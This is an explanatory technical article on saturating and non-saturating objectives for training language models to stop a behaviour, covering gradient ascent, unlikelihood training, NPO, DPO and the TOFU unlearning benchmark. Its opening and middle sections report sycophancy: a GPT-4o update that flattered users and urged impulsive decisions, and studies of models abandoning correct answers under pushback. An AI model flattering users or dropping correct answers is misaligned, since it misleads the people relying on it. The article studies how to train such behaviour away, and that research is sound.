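# Saturating and non-saturating objectives for training language models to stop a behavior

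## How a language model is trained to stop doing something

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make some pieces of text more likely and others less likely. Developers may train a model to stop producing things such as insults, private addresses, instructions for making weapons, or flattery. They can use a saturating objective, where the pressure against the behavior fades as the behavior becomes rare, or a non-saturating objective, where the pressure stays equally strong. The choice can affect what else the model loses during training and how it behaves on requests that merely resemble the ones in its training data.

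Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a well-documented case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, that praised users, endorsed their doubts and urged them toward impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change partly to a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. Sycophancy includes at least two habits, agreeing with false claims and gushing. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most gushing exaggerates the quality of the user's work. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent the two habits separately, so removing one may well leave the other.

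### Scores, probabilities and training steps

A model reads the text so far and gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for long replies, which is one reason the formulas use logarithms.

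Training also needs a measure of how badly the model predicts. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which at a single position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. If the next word is "all", which has probability 0.44, the loss is about 0.8. If it is "that", which has probability 0.08, the loss is about 2.5.

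A gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A step applied directly to the logits raises the correct word's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other word's logit in proportion to that word's own probability. The last two columns below show one such step toward "all", with a step size of 1.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Logit after the step | Probability after the step |
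|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −0.58 | 0.06 |

In a real model, the step changes weights that are also used for every other sentence, so training on one prompt also affects similar prompts. Reversing the sign of the step lowers the probability of "all" and shifts the difference to the other words. An objective saturates if this downward push fades once the word has become improbable. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) applies this test to unlearning losses.

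Because of the spillover, developers want to know how far a model has drifted. They freeze a copy of it, usually from before the intervention, as a reference model, and compare the two with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ p_new(w) · log [ p_new(w) / p_reference(w) ], summed over all tokens w.

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the "before" and "after" columns of the table, it is about 0.08. The result also depends on which model comes first. If the new model does, the sum grows large when the new model favors words that the reference model hardly ever used, and if the reference model does, the sum grows large when the new model stops using words that the reference model used often. Adding a multiple of the KL divergence to the loss penalizes drift, and published methods use both orders.

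### Four ways to discourage a behavior

Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests with good answers. In preference alignment, it learns from comparisons between answers. Most attempts to remove a behavior use methods from the last two stages.

The simplest method is imitation. Developers collect prompts that bring out the behavior, write the replies they would prefer, and train the model on those replies with cross-entropy loss. The preferred reply is, for example, a refusal of a dangerous request or a polite correction of a user who insists that 18 − 12 is 5. The unwanted reply is not in the data, so it becomes rarer only because the preferred reply takes up more of the probability. A model trained this way can learn a fixed reaction to a type of prompt.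 OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training focused on refusals as brittle when the user's intent is unclear, and reports a move toward judging the safety of the answer itself.

Preference pairs put the unwanted reply into the data next to a better one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example a person asks how to embezzle money; the accepted reply declines and the rejected one explains fake expense reports. A popular way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give a loss that for a single pair amounts to

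−(1/β) · log σ( β(A − R) ),

where A is the logarithm of how much likelier the accepted reply is under the current model than under the reference model, R is the same quantity for the rejected reply, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Only the difference A − R counts. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the correction likelier or the flattery rarer, and it can even make both rarer, provided that the flattery falls faster.

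For unlearning, the developer divides the training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the examples on which performance should hold. Zhang and colleagues define the aim as a model that behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would achieve this by definition but takes too much compute, so a common shortcut is to apply gradient ascent, the reversed step described above, to the forget set. The gradient ascent formula has no term for the retrained model, and the developer has to decide when to stop. Many recipes add a loss or a KL term on the retain set to limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), keeps only the rejected half of the DPO loss.

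In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. To discourage a behavior, the developer lowers the score of replies that show it. This training is on-policy because the text comes from the current model. The other methods are commonly off-policy, using text from another source or an earlier version of the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the company's sycophancy measure fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies became 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

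Those figures do not show what happened to users who were right, which depends on how the score treats them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a toy example in which the model judges whether a user's sum is correct. When the user is wrong, the model gets 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s represents how strongly the grader favors agreement. When the user is right, the model gets at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for contradicting them. The model scores highest by agreeing with everyone when s is 1.5, and by giving the honest verdict when s is 0.5. For every value of s, confirming a correct sum scores higher than contradicting it. A cruder penalty on every "you are right" would remove that guarantee.

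### Three meanings of "stop"

Suppose a developer has just trained a model to stop flattering people, and a user correctly says that 18 − 12 is 6. The model seemingly should agree, but whether training makes it do so depends on which of three goals the developer was pursuing, perhaps without having deliberately chosen one.

The developer may want the model to match its baseline, behaving as it would have if it had never learned to flatter. Such a model confirms the sum without adding praise. It also keeps whatever deference the baseline had, which may be a lot. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Straight after pretraining, the models abandoned correct answers 59 to 78 percent of the time when a user pushed back. It is also unclear which earlier version should be the baseline. In one of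 the models, SmolLM3, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 66 percent after pretraining to 43 percent in the finished model, while the rate of echoing users' stated opinions rose from 71 to 92 percent. Returning to the pretrained version would reduce the echoing but make the model abandon correct answers more often. A proper baseline would need the same training minus whatever taught the flattery, which is hard to identify because Yang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they showed after preference alignment.

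A developer may instead want the behavior never to occur, whatever the baseline would do. This is a sensible goal for reciting a private address. It is harder to apply to flattery, because a user who is right and a user who is wrong can get the same reply, and a rule against agreement would prohibit both. Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish "genuine agreement" from "sycophantic agreement" only by whether the user's claim is true, and they restrict the comparison to questions that the model can answer on its own.

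Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Two steering experiments show how much the result depends on the examples used to compute the vector. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, computed a vector from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, regardless of which was correct. It cut agreement by 89 percent on topics where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions, but it also cut agreement with established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14 percent. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed separate vectors for true and false agreement and could suppress or amplify one with little effect on the other. The experiments used different models and tasks, and neither involved training. Still, it seems likely that a model will have trouble learning to tell right users from wrong ones if its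 training data never contrasts them.

The remaining goal is to have the model do something specific instead, and a user who is right then gets the replacement behavior too. If the replacement is disagreement, the model can develop an anti-behavior, a learned tendency to do the opposite of the old habit. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this directly with 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. A simulated user offered the correct answer and added "I am not sure". Three models fine-tuned to disagree with users' mistakes accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these valid corrections, while models that were only prompted to think step by step accepted 61 to 75 percent. The gap is large, although the comparison leaves out the untouched models and the user's hedge gives a model some reason to keep its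 answer. The study's proposed method, which rewards reasoning steps that bring the model closer to the truth, reached 65 to 80 percent.

A milder approach is to replace the unwanted answer with the one the model gives when the user states no opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) records the model's answer to a question, adds a user's preference for a wrong option, and trains the model to answer as it did before. This should work well for every user on a question like 18 − 12, which the model answers correctly on its own. It should work less well for a user who correctly disagrees with the model, because the answer the model has learned to keep is then wrong.

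That side effect may be hard to avoid. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopt an answer from a user and from a source described as reliable. On half the questions, the model had initially been wrong and the answer it was offered was correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21 percent of the time and the reliable source 27 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78 and 98 percent of the time. Opus 5 therefore looks far better if only deference to users is measured, but it also usually failed to follow the reliable source. Prompts that warned models about deferring to users, without mentioning other sources, lowered both rates.

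### The TOFU benchmark

Baselines are easier to obtain for facts than for behaviors. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, built around 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all, from preset details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Because the authors are fictitious, a model cannot have learned about them in pretraining. The model is first fine-tuned on all the pairs, then has to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (2, 10 or 20) and remember the rest. The baseline is a "retain model", another copy of the original model fine-tuned only on the pairs about the authors to be remembered, which takes little compute to make.

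Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain model on the forget set. For each question, the evaluators compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the correct one, with an adjustment for length. For example, the fictional author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction. A model that has not unlearned this will assign "historical fiction" a higher probability than "romance", so its ratio will be low. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then finds the widest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios over the whole forget set. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, roughly the chance of a gap at least that wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means there is little evidence of a difference between the models' ratios. Before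 any unlearning, Llama-2-7B had a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10 percent forget set.

This score penalizes a model that has made the true answers too unlikely as well as one that still knows them, because both will differ from the retain model. But a p-value also depends on the number of questions. The 1 percent task has 40 questions and the 10 percent task has 400, so the same gap gets a better score on the smaller task. The test also uses only the truth ratio, which leaves out other differences from the retain model. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that most methods greatly improved forget quality but still gave much lower probability than retain models did to the answers a retain model would write. Models unlearned with DPO had learned to refuse to answer, which a retain model would rarely do, whereas the benchmark's stated goal is to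 match the retain model's behavior.

Model utility measures how well the model performs outside the forget set. It combines the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so it is close to zero if any of them is. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything therefore scores badly. Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, two variants that added a retain loss or a KL term, and training the model to imitate "I don't know" answers. On the 1 percent task, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. On the larger tasks, the models that scored well on forget quality had become unusable.

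Researchers still use the benchmark widely, though not always with the original scores. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) selects its settings by the harmonic mean of forget quality and model utility, so a method that does well on one and badly on the other gets a low score. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) replaces forget quality with a combination of four measures on which more forgetting always scores better, so a developer who tunes a method to that combination is aiming closer to "never" than to the baseline.

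## What it means for a training objective to saturate

A training objective for suppressing a token saturates if its push on the token's logit shrinks to zero as the token's probability does. The push is the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit, and a plain gradient step lowers the logit by the push times the step size. Ordinary training saturates in this sense, because each step lowers a wrong token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Reversing the ordinary training step to suppress a token doesn't saturate, because the push grows as the token becomes rarer.

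### The push on a single token

Suppose the loss L depends only on p. A small rise in the token's logit raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the chain rule gives

push = p(1 − p) · dL/dp.

The same step raises every other logit in proportion to its token's probability, and these increases add up to the decrease in the unwanted token's logit. As that decrease shrinks, the training signal at the whole position therefore shrinks too.

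Gradient ascent on the loss minimizes log p, where p is the probability the model gives the unwanted token. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, and the derivative of p with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives the derivative of log p with respect to the logit, 1 − p, which approaches 1 as p approaches 0.

Unlikelihood training minimizes −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives an unwanted token. The slope with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), so the push on the token's logit is p. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced this loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models from repeating themselves. When their language model always picked the most likely next token, 43 percent of the four-token sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. They kept the usual cross-entropy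 loss on the true next token and penalized every other token that had already appeared in the passage. They also penalized repeated sequences in text the model generated. Together the two penalties cut repeats to 5 percent, while the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 24.6 to 25.4.

A fading push seems well suited to this task, since many of the penalized tokens, such as "the", will soon be needed again. After training, the model still used recent words. The share of its predicted tokens that had appeared shortly before fell from 62 to 55 percent, compared with 48 percent in human text. The cross-entropy term partly explains this, because it raises the probability of a repeated word wherever that word is correct.

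For an answer one token long, the loss in negative preference optimization (NPO) is (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β), where p_ref is the token's probability under the reference model. Differentiating gives

push = w(1 − p), with w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β).

The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight w. The weight starts at 1, when the trained model and the reference model agree, and falls as the trained model gives the token less probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that the NPO gradient approaches the gradient-ascent gradient as β goes to zero.

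A target-anchored loss can be cross-entropy toward a fixed distribution that gives the token probability q. Its push is p − q, where p is the model's probability for the token. The push is zero when p equals q. When p is below q, the push is negative, so the training step raises the token's probability again.

The table compares the pushes for p_ref = 0.5 and a target of q = 0.05.

| p | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 | Target-anchored |
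|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.77 | −0.045 |

On a single token, NPO with β = 0.1 is hard to distinguish from gradient ascent. It does saturate, because p^0.1 goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. The token has to become about six trillion times less likely than under the reference model before the weight falls to a tenth of its starting value. With β = 1, it has to become only nineteen times less likely.

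A gradient that shrinks as p falls slows suppression but doesn't stop it. Under gradient ascent, each tenfold drop in p takes about the same number of steps. Under unlikelihood training, each tenfold drop eventually takes ten times as many steps as the one before. Under NPO it takes 10^β times as many, or about 1.26 times for β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression trained with plain gradient descent. The distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

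Whether an objective appears to saturate can depend on whether we differentiate it with respect to the logit or the probability p. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write the gradient of gradient ascent as 1/p times the gradient of p. They call 1/p the inverse confidence and consider it the main cause of excessive unlearning. At p = 0.005 this factor is 200, but the slope of p with respect to its own logit is only about 0.005, so the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.995. The derivative of the unlikelihood loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), which never falls below 1, so by that measure unlikelihood training would not saturate at all. Logits are the better variable because the network computes them directly, before the softmax compresses rare tokens into a tiny range of probabilities.

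### A formal definition

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* defines a token-saturating loss for unlearning. Let ℓ be the loss on one answer from the forget set, z_t the logit of the answer's token at position t, and p_t that token's probability. The loss is token-saturating if there is a single function ρ such that

|∂ℓ/∂z_t| ≤ ρ(p_t)

for every token of every answer, where ρ never decreases as p grows and tends to zero as p tends to zero.

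Unlikelihood training on the answer tokens meets this condition with ρ(p) = p. Gradient ascent fails it because its push tends to 1 as p approaches 0. Cross-entropy toward a target also fails, because its push tends to −q and the definition uses the absolute value, which counts upward pushes as well as downward ones. The bound must also hold for each token separately. An answer contains many easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word, that stay probable throughout unlearning. Under this definition, their high probability cannot sustain the push on a token that has already become rare.

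The definition doesn't specify how quickly the push must shrink as the token's probability p falls. A push that shrinks like p^0.1 and one that shrinks like p both qualify, although the table shows that they are very different at the probabilities that matter in practice. A developer who learns that a loss is token-saturating therefore still needs to know how rare a token must be before the push becomes small. The definition also doesn't specify where the loss is lowest.

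### From single tokens to whole answers

NPO normally compares the probabilities of whole answers, which are products over tokens. If every token in a 50-token answer has become ten times less likely than under the reference model, the whole answer is 10^50 times less likely, and with β = 0.1 the weight is about 0.00002. With the same tenfold fall per token, the weight is 0.89 for a single token and 0.48 for a five-token answer. A β that barely saturates the objective on one token therefore saturates it almost completely on an answer of ordinary length, and training continues to lower the probability of short answers after it has nearly stopped doing so for long ones.

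*Crossing the Margin Cliff* derives that the push on each token is the shared weight times 1 − p_t, so suppressing a few tokens weakens the push on all the others. Suppose that five of the 50 tokens spell out an author's birthplace and become a thousand times less likely, while the other 45 do not change. The weight falls to 0.06 for all 50. This is useful if the remaining tokens are ordinary grammar, which the model should keep. It is a drawback if the answer also names the author's parents, because most of the push against that fact is gone while the model is still as likely to produce it.

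The shared weight also means that NPO meets the formal definition only under a condition. If one token of a two-token answer falls in probability from 0.5 to 0.05 while the other rises from 0.05 to 0.5, their product is unchanged, so the weight is still 1. The push on the token that fell is then 0.95, the same as under gradient ascent. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* therefore assumes in its proof that no answer token has become likelier than it was under the reference model. This held at every checkpoint examined in the paper, as one would expect for models trained only to make those answers less likely.

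Wang and colleagues test a version of NPO that gives each token its own weight, computed from that token's probability alone. The difference in scale shows in their tuned values of β, which are 0.5 for ordinary NPO and 4 or 5 for the token-wise version. With β = 4, a token at half its reference probability has a weight of only 0.12.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is harder to classify because it saturates as the gap between the accepted and rejected replies widens, and the rejected reply can become extremely rare without that happening. Differentiating the loss given earlier shows that the pressure on the rejected reply is σ(β(R − A)), where R and A are the changes in the log-probabilities of the rejected and accepted replies relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, R = −20 and A = 0, the pressure is 0.12. If A is also −20, the pressure is 0.5, the same as at the start of training.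 DPO therefore does not satisfy the token-saturating definition.

### Bounded losses, fading pushes and nonzero targets

A loss can have a lowest possible value, a push that fades, or a minimum at some probability above zero. These three properties are separate but easy to confuse, so the table gives each one for six losses. The fifth loss comes from *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026), and the last is an artificial example.

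| Loss on one token | Lowest value | Push as p nears 0 | p at which the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p (gradient ascent) | no limit | 1, downward | 0 |
| −log(1 − p) (unlikelihood) | 0 | fades to 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | fades to 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy toward q | entropy of the target | q, upward | q |
| p^β · log p | −1/(eβ) | fades to 0 | e^(−1/β) |
| −log(1 − log p) | no limit | fades to 0 | 0 |

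The push of gradient ascent always lies between 0 and 1, so its gradient on the logits is bounded. But the gradient does not vanish, and because a logit can fall forever, a steady push on it lowers the loss without limit. A loss with a lower limit therefore cannot keep pushing a token down at full strength indefinitely.

A loss can have no floor even if its push goes to zero. The push of the artificial loss is (1 − p)/(1 − log p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.005. It goes to zero as p does, but so slowly that the loss keeps falling without limit.

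The losses in unlikelihood training and NPO are bounded below, and their gradients shrink as the probability p of the behavior falls, but both losses are still lowest at p = 0. Neither formula specifies how often the behavior should occur, so a developer who uses either one alone is still training the model never to produce it. Because the gradients shrink, the model moves slowly through the region near the baseline, and the exact stopping point matters less than it does with gradient ascent.

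An objective that trains the model toward a target distribution may or may not saturate. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* examines two unlearning methods of this kind. UNDIAL uses cross-entropy toward a flattened copy of the original model's predictions. The unwanted token keeps some probability in that copy, so the push on the token does not vanish as its probability p approaches zero. JensUn minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence to a target that gives the unwanted token almost no probability. Its push shrinks roughly like p · |log p|, which makes it token-saturating.

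The loss that Yüce and colleagues use, p^β · log p, is the hardest to classify because it both saturates and has a target. Its push is p^β(1 − p)(1 + β log p). With β = 1, the push is zero at the target, p = 0.37. It is 0.08 at p = 0.5 and −0.09 at p = 0.05, so the loss lowers a token above the target and raises one below it. At p = 0.005 the push is only −0.02, so a token far below the target is pushed back up weakly. Under cross-entropy, by contrast, the upward push is strongest at zero. A smaller β lowers the target steeply, to about 0.00005 at β = 0.1.

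Nearly the same formula can describe an objective with no target. Wang and colleagues multiply log p by p^α and treat the factor as a weight on gradient ascent. If the software holds that weight constant while it computes the gradient, the downward push is p^α(1 − p), which is never negative, so the loss keeps pushing p toward zero. If the software differentiates the weight too, the loss has a target. With α = 5, which Wang and colleagues use for the smaller forget sets, the differentiated version would stop pushing p down at 0.82. Comparing results under the two names therefore requires checking which gradient the code computes.

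Yüce and colleagues tested these losses on the TOFU task of forgetting 10 percent of the authors. They scored each loss by the reduction in forget-set knowledge minus the damage to retained answers, both judged by a language model. With labels marking which tokens carry the facts, gradient ascent scored 39.5 and p^β · log p scored 86.2. The p^β · log p loss removed 90 percent of the measured knowledge, compared with 47 percent for gradient ascent, and the damage to retained answers was 4 percent instead of 8. Weighted gradient ascent without labels scored 41.5, slightly more than plain gradient ascent with perfect labels.

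So identifying which tokens to suppress was not enough to make gradient ascent work. Yüce and colleagues attribute the gain to saturation, which they describe as a brake on over-forgetting. That is plausible, but replacing log p with p^β · log p changes all three properties at once, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the fading push and how much from the target above zero. A run with the weight held constant would separate the two. Each result also comes from a single training run of a one-billion-parameter model.

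A loss labeled "non-saturating" can still meet the definition of a saturating one. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* proposes a penalty on the margin, the logarithm of the unwanted token's probability minus that of its strongest competitor. The push is σ(5(m − m_ref)), where m is the current margin and m_ref is the margin in a model trained without the forget set. Suppose the competitor has probability 0.2 and m_ref is −4. When the unwanted token has probability 0.01, the push is 0.99, compared with 0.01 under unlikelihood training. But the push falls to 0.5 at the reference margin, where the token's probability is about 0.004, and to less than 0.01 when the probability is 0.0013. As the unwanted token's probability goes to zero, the strongest competitor's cannot also go to zero, because the other tokens share the remaining probability. The margin therefore falls without limit and the push vanishes.

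This penalty is token-saturating by the paper's own definition. The paper's label still makes sense for the range it focuses on, where NPO's gradient has already weakened before the model reaches the reference margin. The paper links this early weakening to suppressed content being easy to restore. The penalty is also not target-anchored, since it never pushes the token's probability back up.

### The push in a full training run

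A developer rarely trains on a forget loss alone, and the fade matters most when another term pulls the other way. Consider a token that is the right continuation in 20 percent of the retained text with a given context, and the wrong thing to write in the forget set. Cross-entropy on the retained text pulls its probability toward 0.2. Add a forget loss with a relative strength of 0.3, and let p_ref be 0.5 for NPO. The token settles where the two pushes balance:

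| Forget loss | Probability at balance |
|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.15 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0.11 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Gradient ascent | none; falls toward 0 without end |

When the token's probability is near zero, the retained text pulls it up with a force of about 0.2, while gradient ascent pushes it down with a force of 0.3, and neither force fades. If the strength of gradient ascent were reduced to 0.1, the probability would instead settle at 0.11. The result therefore depends on whether the developer chose a strength above or below 0.2, a threshold that differs for every token and that nobody measures in advance. With a saturating loss, the probability always settles above zero, because the downward push eventually becomes weaker than any fixed pull. For unlikelihood training, it settles at 0.2 divided by one plus the strength, so even a strength of 1 leaves the probability at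 0.1.

The example also shows that knowing whether an objective saturates isn't enough to predict how rare a token will become. NPO with β = 0.1 saturates on a single token, but still makes that token about 300 times rarer than unlikelihood training does. When the retained text never contains the token, nothing counteracts these losses, and all of them drive its probability toward zero.

Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both train with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. If all the gradients shrink together gradually, this division cancels most of the shrinkage, and the steps stay about the same size. Zhang and colleagues note this scale invariance when they vary the strength of the retain loss. Saturation therefore works by reducing the influence of examples the model has already unlearned relative to those it has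 not, and of the forget loss as a whole relative to the retain loss. When a saturating loss is the only term, its shrinking gradients do not automatically stop the updates.

These calculations assume that the unwanted text stays in the training data, however rarely the model comes to write it. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a penalty can also fade because the model no longer writes the unwanted reply, so the grader never scores it.

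### Other uses of the word

Machine learning researchers used "saturate" for a different problem well before language-model unlearning. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. The generator is trained to raise D for its own images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) first had the generator minimize log(1 − D). They observed that early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects the generator's poor images, this loss saturates and may give the generator too little gradient to learn from. They proposed maximizing log D instead, which leads to the same end point but gives much stronger gradients early in training. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) lists this replacement as the "non-saturating game".

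The algebra is the same as for suppression. Both losses push D, the discriminator's output, upward. The gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit has size D under the original loss and 1 − D under the replacement, so for an image with D = 0.01 the sizes are 0.01 and 0.99. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) plots the cost of an image against the discriminator's output, and the curve for the original loss is nearly flat where the discriminator rates the image as almost certainly fake.

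The gradient disappears at a low D when the generator is failing and has the most to learn, but at a low p it disappears because suppression has worked and little is left to do. If the names referred to what happens near the goal, they would have to be swapped, because as D approaches 1, the "non-saturating" push of 1 − D fades and the "saturating" push of D reaches full strength. The preference for non-saturating losses in image generation is therefore not a reason to use them to remove a behavior.

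*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "saturation" for a way of weighting tokens that emphasizes those the model has not yet sufficiently unlearned. One such weight, p/(p + τ) with τ set to 1, multiplies the push of gradient ascent and makes it fade roughly in proportion to p. The paper contrasts saturation weights with importance weights, which stay fixed during training at 0.7 for tokens that people had marked as essential to the answer and 0.3 for the rest. These fixed weights change which tokens gradient ascent pushes hardest but leave it non-saturating.

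This usage agrees with the definition by gradients, and Yang and colleagues place NPO in the saturation group. They also find that when the weights differ too sharply between tokens, the model does not unlearn enough, and when the weights are too even, it loses much more of what it was supposed to keep. In NPO, β controls how sharply the weights differ.

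## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Early unlearning methods for language models mostly relied on gradient ascent, whose updates don't weaken as training proceeds. Since 2024 the usual starting point has been negative preference optimization (NPO), which uses the same update but shrinks it as the forget set becomes less probable under the model. Many later losses differ from NPO mainly in the criterion for shrinking the update.

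### Why gradient ascent collapses

Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent alone to train Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 5 percent of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. Model utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality, which measures how close the model is to one never trained on data about those authors, rose briefly and then fell too, and the model began to produce gibberish. They named this pattern catastrophic collapse.

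Logistic regression shows why gradient ascent keeps changing a model that has already forgotten an example. The model has a weight vector θ and gives an input x the logit θ · x for one of two labels. To make the model forget that label, gradient ascent changes θ by −η(1 − p)x, where η is the step size and p is the label's probability. Once p is close to zero, the change is about −ηx at every step, so the logit keeps falling by about η‖x‖² per step. Each step also changes the logit of any other input x′ by about −η(x · x′), so the logits of similar inputs keep falling at a constant rate too. Zhang and colleagues make the argument about constant steps for linear classifiers with any number of labels.

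Suppose ‖x‖² is 1, the step size is 1, the label starts at a probability of 0.5, and a retained input has an overlap x · x′ of 0.05. Gradient ascent brings the forgotten label's probability below 1 percent in six steps. The odds of the same label on the retained input have then fallen by about a fifth, which may be tolerable, but after 100 steps they have fallen by a factor of about 140. NPO with β = 1 takes about 30 steps to reach 1 percent, but after 100 steps it has lowered the odds on the retained input by only about a quarter.

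Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent with a cross-entropy loss on the retain set. The added loss helps, but in the TOFU experiments of Zhang and colleagues, forget quality still peaked and then collapsed.

### Deriving NPO from preference pairs

NPO treats each answer in the forget set as the rejected half of a preference pair whose accepted half is missing. Zhang and colleagues start from the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss given earlier, −(1/β) · log σ(β(A − R)), delete the accepted answer's term A and double the result:

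NPO loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−βR) = (2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β).

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the whole answer under the current model and the reference model, so R = log(π/π_ref). The second form follows because σ(−t) = 1/(1 + eᵗ).

Deleting A is the same as fixing it at zero, so the pressure depends only on the forget-set answer, and the developer no longer has to write a replacement answer. But the derivation doesn't show that the loss is right for unlearning, because DPO is based on a model of how people choose between two answers, and here there is only one. Wang and colleagues describe the step as heuristic.

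The factor of 2 makes NPO agree with gradient ascent when β is small. Expanding the logarithm for small βR gives

NPO loss ≈ (2/β) · log 2 + R + βR²/4.

The first term is a constant and the last one vanishes as β goes to zero. The remaining term, R, is the gradient-ascent loss log π minus another constant. But the expansion is accurate only while βR is close to zero, and R keeps falling during training, so for any fixed β, NPO starts out like gradient ascent and departs from it later.

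### The theorem on drift

The theorem on logistic regression mentioned earlier puts bounds on the drift. Zhang and colleagues take plain gradient descent steps on a forget set of n examples, with no retain loss, and measure drift as the overall size of the change in the logits on those n examples. After t steps,

gradient ascent: C₁ηt/√n ≤ drift ≤ C₂ηt/√n

NPO: C₁√n · log(1 + C₂ηt/n) ≤ drift ≤ C₁√n · log(1 + C₃ηt/n)

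Each loss has its own constants, which do not depend on t. The NPO bounds grow only with the logarithm of t, so Zhang and colleagues say that NPO progresses toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

The theorem assumes that there are at least as many weights as examples, that the inputs have bounded lengths, and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning the dot product of any two is at most a constant divided by n. A step on one example then hardly changes the logits of the others, so the analysis can treat each example almost separately. All the updates are combinations of the forget-set inputs, so under these assumptions the weights drift at the same rate as the logits.

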